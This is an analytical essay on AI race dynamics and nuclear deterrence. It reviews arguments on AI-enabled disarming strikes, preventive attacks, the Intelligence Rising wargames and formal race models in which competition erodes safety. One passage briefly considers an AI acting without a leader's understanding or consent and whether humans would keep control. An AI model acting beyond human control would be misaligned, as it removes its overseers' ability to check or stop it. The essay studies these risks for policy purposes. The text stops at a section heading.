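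*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much victory must be worth before a first strike makes sense:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from trying. If I is small enough to ignore, a 13 percent chance of success means that victory must be worth about six and a half times the damage to justify the strike. At 82 percent, it needs to be worth only about a fifth of the damage. The formula uses the same D for every failure, although two surviving warheads would do far less harm than 200. Even so, most governments would not accept a fifth of the damage from a nuclear attack on their own country for anything except survival.

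The paper then leaves retaliation out of its model of the AGI race because it assumes that whoever built AGI first would dominate in every domain, an assumption Fearon disputes.

### Whether a large lead would make disarmament affordable

The best argument against Fearon on his own terms is about cost. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible, but that the defender could always make it more expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, nobody can afford to stop a large arsenal. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader could then build fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival was still paying the old prices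 for new submarines and silos.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. His example interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold saving, whereas a tenfold saving would only match the missile's price. He bases his forecast partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so most of the remaining saving would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of that, since testing and low production volumes account for much of the price of aerospace parts.

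However, a very rich leader might not need a cost advantage. If its economy were ten times larger than its rival's, it could match the rival's spending with little strain. The rival's best response would be to buy things much cheaper than missiles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers, none of which requires advanced AI. These measures would work only until the leader learned to defeat them, and the rival might not know when that had happened.

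Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral objections that helped restrain Truman.

### Human countermeasures and a superhuman planner

Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge these questions at all. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". People speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The countermeasures in Fearon's essay address attacks people have already thought of. Rendall and colleagues also reject his reluctance to reason about something nobody can yet conceive of. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological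 warfare is a real danger.

This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it provides no estimate of how likely he is to be wrong. Some of his limits would hold against any opponent, though others are weaker than they look. A random route stops an attacker from predicting where a submarine will go, but not from following it. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. A leader could also test part of its plan in peacetime by tracking submarines for months and checking its estimates whenever one returned to port, but nobody can rehearse destroying every weapon at once while the enemy reacts.

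A human leader would also have to trust the plan. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still be unwilling to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. The more the plan depended on reasoning beyond human understanding, the less he could check it. If the AI acted without waiting for his decision, it would be hard to say that he still controlled it. An AI powerful enough to act without a leader's understanding or consent would therefore be the hardest kind for any state to monopolise. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the real question is whether humans would remain in control at all, and Fearon says that he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency.

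### Dominance without a strike

Fearon is mainly concerned with invasion and coercion, but a sole holder might not need either if it could persuade people on a huge scale. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade large majorities of whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. There is already some evidence that AI can persuade individuals. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which Rendall and colleagues cite, reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts. Turning a rival's officers against their government would be much harder than persuading individuals.

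Economic growth is the more serious possibility. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and Winter-Levy observes that this has not allowed Washington to dictate to Moscow on matters Russia considers vital. But a threat of nuclear war is believable only over something vital. If a sole holder's companies undersold every competitor and its rival's allies gradually changed sides, no single loss would be worth a nuclear war. The rival could keep its territory and government while losing nearly all its influence abroad. Winter-Levy adds that technological superiority does not automatically bring political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. In those wars, however, the weaker side won by fighting an occupying army, and a rival that had not been invaded would have no such army to fight.

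### Speed of attack and speed of adaptation

The dispute about a first strike is mostly about whether defenders would have time to adapt. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the critical question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, there is a dangerous period, even if those states would eventually have caught up. Fearon himself says it would help if defenders had time to build and adjust.

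Nuclear forces normally change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which the US Navy began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade. A state could disperse its launchers or add decoys much sooner, but only if it knew it was in danger.

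Whether rivals would have warning depends on how the leader gained its advantage. They would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could start to respond before the system was complete. They might see nothing if the leader simply became much better at interpreting data it already collected. Such a breakthrough could come quickly and in secret, which makes it the most worrying case for Fearon's argument. But the leader would also face delays, because its armed forces would need time to test a new method, change their plans and convince decision-makers before attacking.

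Two people who agree about submarines and decoys could therefore still disagree about whether superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence, because one expects decades of gradual improvement and the other a few months of explosive progress. They might also disagree about how much risk the holder would accept, since a government that would not tolerate the loss of one city needs far better odds than one that would. Rivals would have to guess both the pace of progress and the holder's tolerance for risk, and fear of a disarming strike could affect their behaviour even if the strike were impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

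## Whether a state that is losing the race would attack

A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, or just its place among the great powers, would have a motive to attack while it still could. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how strong that motive would be if progress towards AGI were fast. From three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

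Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the states that are behind to use force, through sabotage. Burdette and Demelash think the leading state is more likely to attack, which partly reverses the usual argument that a monopoly would be destabilising. On their view, a monopoly would still be destabilising, but more of the danger would come from the holder's fear of losing it.

### Four things an attacker would weigh

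RAND also published the study under a new title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The study's framework has four variables, according to the newsletter Import AI.

The odds of an attack depend partly on the expected shift in power. They are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. On this account, an intelligence explosion is about the most dangerous forecast a leader could believe. A government that expected to catch up in a few years, as Stalin could, would have much less reason to attack.

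Whether a losing state would attack also depends on whether the attack would work. The attacker would have to set its rival back for long enough to matter, but it would not have to escape unharmed. In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that a losing state might accept damage to both sides' AI industries because its rival would lose more.

Whether a state attacks also depends on how much it could lose by doing so. Missile strikes on American or Chinese territory would risk nuclear war, whereas a state loses little by launching a cyberattack or bribing an engineer. Mueller notes that when a state has little to lose by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even if the attack will almost certainly fail. Covert sabotage could therefore be common even if war is unlikely.

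The last variable is whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. American AGI would leave both Britain and China weaker relative to the United States, but only China has much reason to expect that Washington would use the advantage against it. A planned war becomes likely only when several of these considerations favour it, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash put the overall risk so low.

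For the same reasons, a holder might be more dangerous than a challenger. Before anyone has AGI, a challenger would have to start a war based on a forecast of what the technology could do, against a rival whose ordinary forces were intact. A holder would already know what the technology could do, and if AGI had given it better weapons, it could attack with fewer losses and a better chance of success. Truman's restraint before 1949 is a poor guide to what a president would do without the military obstacles he faced.

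### The Intelligence Rising games

No government has been in this position, so some researchers ask people to act it out. One such game, Intelligence Rising, grew out of a 2017 role-playing exercise in Oxford and Cambridge. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

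Most games had eight to twelve players. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The others were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. In about 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

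The players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a blockade, and assigns its researchers to projects on a chart of future technologies. All the teams commit to their moves before they know what the others are doing, and they can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens by rolling dice and comparing the teams' scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. "Radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI, is at the top of the chart. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

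By the last turns, the players had usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese one. In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from getting transformative AI. The facilitators give no count. They write in their summary that races often ended this way, while *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), an Axios article about the game, says "sometimes".

Many of these attacks fell short of war. The paper's example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt Alphabet's research or steal the result. Armed force usually mattered little before the end of a game, except over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade the island and seize its chip factories. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

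Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events. A theft on the final turn could wipe out years of advantage, and the facilitators consider such thefts one of the most likely triggers for a full-scale war late in the race. This complicates the argument that a rival able to steal the leader's models would have no need to attack, because even if the theft satisfied the rival, the leader could panic when it discovered that its lead was gone.

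The experience left Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about a war over AI. Sometimes the leading companies neglected safety as they raced, and the other side attacked out of fear of what they were about to release. But the facilitators also frequently saw careful safety work wasted because a rival started a conflict to avoid permanent domination by a country with different values. Attacks on careless developers fit the race claim, but attacks on careful ones are better evidence for the monopoly claim, because more attention to safety would not have prevented them.

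The facilitators' preferred remedy is an early agreement that whoever succeeds first will respect other states' independence. They ask what would stop the winner from breaking its promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem again, but have no ready answer. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one side usually cheated.

### How the rules shape the results

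Intelligence Rising is a game designed to model a race, so it will tend to produce one. Its designers made companies outpace any government that did not act early. They also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, though they were surprised by how accurate this pace turned out to be. Teams can win by accumulating military or cyber power, and the game ends soon after somebody deploys transformative AI. A team that is about to lose can therefore start a war without facing the aftermath, whereas a real government would have to live with it.

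The moderator's opinions also affect how the game goes. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That was reasonable, but another moderator might have ruled differently, and the rest of the game would have followed from that ruling.

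The three facilitators also helped to design the game and wrote the paper about it. They had completed written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so much of their evidence comes from memory. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They also observed that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, but the players were mostly European and American, so this shows how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders.

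One result is harder to explain by bias. No team postponed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players thought about AI risk for a living, so one would expect them to be more cautious than the executives they were playing. They may have taken more risks because nobody gets hurt in a game. Even so, competition affected people who already knew the arguments against haste. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone reached AGI, and their games often ended better.

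In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to analyse the race and finds that adding shared dangers to the payoffs, such as misuse or AI with the wrong aims, could create conditions for cooperation. RAND's Day After AGI exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), leave out the causes of a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads participants through an emergency that the designers have already written. The exercises can test how an American government might respond, but they cannot show how often such an emergency would arise, because the designers build it into every session.

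Games are better for learning how a war might start than for estimating its probability. Intelligence Rising puts its players in almost exactly the situation that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, so the attacks in the game do not contradict their low estimate. Every team can see on the game's chart that transformative AI is coming soon and will change everything, whereas real leaders would have to guess.

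### Mueller on what leaders believe

For the AI race to cause a war, it must make some leader want to use force, and deterrence must then fail. Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more to both than how fast AGI is approaching or what it will actually do. Fearon may be right that no AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, but a government that believed otherwise might still attack.

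Doubts about AGI could equally keep the peace. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work through espionage and then put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's system. Delaney reports scepticism about current methods, and if Chinese leaders shared it and were wrong, they might not feel threatened until it was too late to prevent a monopoly. The outcome would be peaceful at first, but China would depend entirely on how the holder behaved.

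Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterrence because states are often hostile to each other but have rarely gone to war, particularly over the past 80 years. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. As a warning, he cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race would feel similarly desperate.

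Governments can try to prevent an attack by making it likely to fail, by threatening retaliation, or by making peace more attractive. Mueller warns that these methods can conflict. A country that hardens its data centres is harder to attack, but leaving them exposed would reassure its rivals. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, because the attacker may expect to escape blame. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

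Some precautions avoid these conflicts. Backup systems and better ways of tracing cyberattacks would protect a country without threatening anyone. Mueller also advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its military power. Trump did the opposite when he said that whoever wins AI wins. Mueller concedes that Washington has less influence over these expectations than AI companies, which have a strong incentive to make big promises because they attract investment. Frelinger and Mueller later built their AGI Rideout strategy around the same problem, the expectation that the first country to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

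If AGI really would be overwhelming, however, a government that played it down would leave its own officials unprepared. Import AI describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, because teaching leaders how powerful the technology could be might make them more willing to attack. Leaders' beliefs may decide whether there is a war, but the technology's real powers will eventually affect those beliefs. Staying quiet about those powers would not work for long, because a demonstration of AI as dramatic as Hiroshima could change every government's mind within days.

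### Kreps's case for speed

Kreps wants to shorten the uncertain period before AGI because she worries more about ignorance than about exaggeration. But Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident, and he blames major wars largely on clever leaders who had reasonably good information and made bad decisions. If he is right, reducing uncertainty would prevent fewer wars than Kreps hopes.

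Kreps wants to move fast, but she also assumes a "moderate" level of transparency, in which governments and leading companies can see one another's test results and the scale of their training, while designs and data stay secret. Outsiders could check some of this from electricity use, records of computing power and audits of hardware. After AGI arrived, states and companies would run separate forecasting systems and test them with common methods, so that rivals had similar expectations about where a crisis might lead. Because Kreps does not want AGI to be a secret weapon for whoever gets there first, her argument does not support Aschenbrenner, who also wants to move fast but hopes that one side will win.

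Suppose, for illustration, that the uncertain period lasts ten years and carries a 2 percent risk of war each year. The total risk is then about 18 percent. Cutting the period to three years reduces the total to about 6 percent if the yearly risk stays the same. But if hurrying raises the yearly risk to 7 percent, the total is about 20 percent, slightly higher than without hurrying. In this example, hurrying reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk stays below roughly three times its original level.

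The calculation also assumes that the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives, but Kreps's own historical examples suggest it might not. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after the first atomic bombs, when each side still had to guess the other's intentions.

Kreps's case depends on competitors becoming more open as they speed up, because transparency would have to keep the yearly risk down. She recognises that they have an incentive to become more secretive instead. A country that reveals its progress while its rival does not may lose ground, so each may prefer secrecy even though both would be safer if both were open. She hopes that fear of a catastrophic mistake will persuade them to open up in small steps that each can verify. She also points to the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. But a published model reveals little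 about the models a company has not released.

The evidence so far is mostly against her. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI research had gone from very open to much more secretive within several years of rapid progress. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are a more recent example. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why governments would struggle to do better. Civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need deep access to both, and might learn trade secrets or military weaknesses. Governments will learn some things by spying, and Delaney expects China to be able to track technical progress inside American projects because their security is poor. But espionage gives each government a private and partial picture, and a country that discovers a spy has a reason to become more secretive.

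Even the openness Kreps wants might not prevent an attack. In Intelligence Rising, technology companies almost always raced when all their research was public. Public research was also one way the losing bloc learned that the leader was close to success and needed to be stopped. Fearon's declining state likewise attacks even though it has perfect information. Openness calms a rival only if it reveals something reassuring, such as a small lead or a slow pace.

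Burdette and Demelash find that leaders who expect rapid change are more inclined to attack, so speed makes such news less likely. Most of the benefits Kreps describes come from openness, which states could pursue without speeding up. If they sped up and the openness never followed, they would reach the most dangerous stage sooner without knowing any more about each other.

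## A mathematical model of how racing lowers safety

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether racing makes war more likely, but those who see the race as the main danger also argue that competitors take less care over safety because they fear losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a short mathematical model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*, which AI & Society published in 2016. People still cite it in the debate over superintelligence, including Rendall and colleagues, who warn that whoever is prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

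### The rules of the model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

Only the winning team builds an AI. The AI works with probability s, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster caused by any team at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

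Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so the most capable team usually wins when µ is large. When µ is small, a team can often win by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

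In the model, more safety always means less speed, and complete safety always prevents disaster. A team without rivals would have no reason to hurry, so it would choose complete safety and run no risk. These assumptions mean that all the risk in the model comes from the race. The model can show how competition might reduce safety and what would make this worse, but it cannot show that competition causes most of the real danger, because it leaves out the possibility that a careful developer working alone might still fail.

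### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams whose capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses a safety level L, and its rival can respond in two ways.

If the rival lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability L. The rival values that success at 1 − e, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)L.

To overtake, the rival has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its safety must be slightly below L − D. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be almost L − D.

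Overtaking is worthwhile when

L − D > (1 − e)L

which simplifies to L > D/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to D/e without giving the rival a reason to overtake. Any lower level would add risk for nothing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This is the formula in the paper. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when the leader's safety is D/e, the second team has no reason to cut its own safety to compete, because the gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

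With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At that level, the leader would only tie with a rival that took no precautions, so if it were any safer, that rival would win. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The rival can then expect half of 0.6, or 0.3, from letting the leader win. Overtaking would give it slightly less than 0.6 − 0.3, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try.

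The rival never overtakes the leader, but the possibility that it might makes the leader less careful. If the teams are exactly equal and feel any enmity, they take no precautions and disaster is certain. Real developers would presumably stop before that point, but the result shows how strong the pressure to cut precautions is when a tiny advantage decides the race.

The formula supports part of Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead. In his example of too small a lead, a country is two months ahead and needs a six-month pause. If complete safety took six months, D would be one third, and a race between bitter enemies would carry a 67 percent chance of disaster. A two-year lead would make D equal to 4, which is more than enough for complete safety. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, so a race for dominance that made the two countries more hostile could cancel much of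 the benefit. The model also assumes that every team understands the risk and wants to avoid a disaster. Rendall and colleagues doubt this is true of the Trump administration.

### Why information can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider two settings in which teams know less. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the other, each team knows neither. They thought the second setting was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work.

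When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's success, so it gains εse/µ. But its AI is also riskier in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams choose more safety. In both settings, safety is capped at 1, as before.

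For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

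Complete ignorance of capabilities is always safest, because teams cannot tell when taking a risk would help them win. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also take big risks if they find they are nearly equal. As µ grows, two teams become less likely to be close, but the chance that both are weak falls much faster, so public information is less safe than private information when skill matters a lot.

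The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that danger increases the more teams know about each other. In the fourth row of the table, public information is safer than private information, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind knows it can be careful and still win.

These results do not directly contradict Kreps, who wants openness because it could prevent wars caused by misjudgment. The model does not include war, so openness could both make an attack less likely and make developers less careful.

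### Why more teams usually make the race more dangerous

If capabilities are public, adding teams always increases the danger, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. With full enmity and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Adding teams also increases the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

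When each team knows only its own capability, adding competitors can reduce the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in this setting, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. But this holds only if the teams don't learn each other's strength, so Armstrong and colleagues generally prefer encouraging teams to merge.

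The teams themselves would benefit from an enforceable agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and gives a formula for each team's average payoff. For two bitter enemies with public capabilities and µ = 1, that payoff is one sixth. If both could commit to complete safety, each would still win half the time and the AI would always work, so the average payoff would be one half, three times as much. One of the teams would still have an incentive to break the agreement.

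### Adding luck to the race

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A state that is ahead after subtracting its precautions wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 1, a lead of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. At m = 6, it wins 86 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and its safety approaches D/e, which confirms the original formula. The laggard's safety approaches 1 − e times the leader's. In the example with a lead of 0.3, that is zero at full enmity and 0.3 at an enmity of 0.5.

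Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners is less likely to change the result. It also changes the finding about information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, states that learn they are close gain less from recklessness, and showing weak states that they are far behind has a larger benefit.

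Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and funding rose sharply. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and could become dangerous near the end.

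Two of the historical examples given by Emery-Xu and colleagues show that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had learned that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Proof of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, proved what the Soviet Union could do, and the US government responded by speeding up a project it had neglected. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since nobody measured how much safety either country gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

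In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster. This is more realistic for AI, because several companies test powerful systems before anyone has won. If the loser's precautions also count, each state benefits less from its own care and so takes less of it. Each chooses half as much safety as in the basic version when neither state knows its capability, enmity is full and both states' precautions count equally, unless the cap at complete safety applies.

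### Desperate laggards and safer technology

In the original model, teams choose once and cannot wait to learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state may learn more while it waits, and once it has fully mastered the technology, it can use the technology without risk.

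In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. When enmity is high, a fairly capable state that is somewhat behind may gamble on a technology it barely understands because it would probably lose otherwise. If it catches up, it has less need to gamble. A weak or less hostile laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up.

A moderate lead could therefore be worse than no lead, if it is big enough to make the rival desperate but too small to make it give up. Aschenbrenner wants a much larger lead, but a country trying to build one would have to pass through a moderate lead first.

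Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because states become more willing to use it. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can wait. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too. Safety research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the total risk. A much larger improvement would still lower the total risk, because even frequent attempts would then rarely go wrong.

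In both their model and that of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity never reduces the danger. A leader may also be able to persuade a laggard to stop competing by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to this pact without outside enforcement.

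### Competition between companies

The danger also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only developers who ignore safety bear the risk, so a careful developer can hope that a reckless one will ruin itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes, like Armstrong and colleagues, that a disaster would hit everyone, so waiting gives no protection against the leader's mistakes.

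*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more companies, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

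That critical number also affects policy. Giving every company more computing power always speeds up AGI, but when there are few companies it can reduce the risk, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. With many companies it increases the risk. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one company could convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too.

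*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead companies to deploy too early, because being first is an advantage, but that they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company has less reason to cut corners if coming second is still profitable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might matter during the period when AI goes from automating machine learning engineering (the technical work of building AI models) to surpassing human experts in every field. In the main example, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power they could use to improve AI, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 4 percent. Requiring each company to spend a quarter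 of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race in any other way, would reduce the chance only to 54 percent.

In this model, companies hurry because speed helps them win the prize and because each bears only part of the extra danger it creates. First removing the competition for the prize would eliminate more than 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share would fall to 69 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75.

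These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on improving AI, then set the rewards for speed at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore cannot predict how fast real companies would race. Gan also shows that slowing down can increase the risk if safety research makes too little progress during the extra time spent with a dangerous system.

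### Openness when rivals can respond

Armstrong and colleagues treat information as knowledge of a rival's strength. Rivals can also observe and respond to each other's actions, which is impossible when everyone makes a single choice at the start. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each can immediately see the other stop, a company can stop first once the danger is high enough, knowing that its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

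*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and restart development, and can hide a new system until they deploy it. A company can therefore break an informal agreement to go slowly and build up a lead before anyone notices. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the company hides its work for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. Restraint is harder to maintain the longer companies can hide their progress, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies would benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR report on systems before release. This assumes that the companies would rather hold back if their rivals did.

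*Racing to Ruin* shows that when companies only partly trust each other, detecting a rival's actions quickly can make restraint harder, because each company is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is even faster.

Sharing research has a different effect from revealing how strong a team is. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would make everyone's systems more dangerous, including its own. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release. In terms of the 2013 model, partial publication might shrink the leader's advantage without eliminating it, leaving the leader less room for safety.

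## Two accounts of the choice to race or hold back

Most of the models that followed Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's deal with how careful each team will be once the teams are already competing. But a government first has to choose whether to race for superintelligence at all. Two papers treat this choice as a game between rivals such as the United States and China, and their accounts of what kind of game it is seem at first to conflict.

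*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) puts more weight on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race.

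Rivals in a trust dilemma only have to convince each other that they will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so the two would have to change the rewards or find a way to punish cheating.

### The racers' own assumptions

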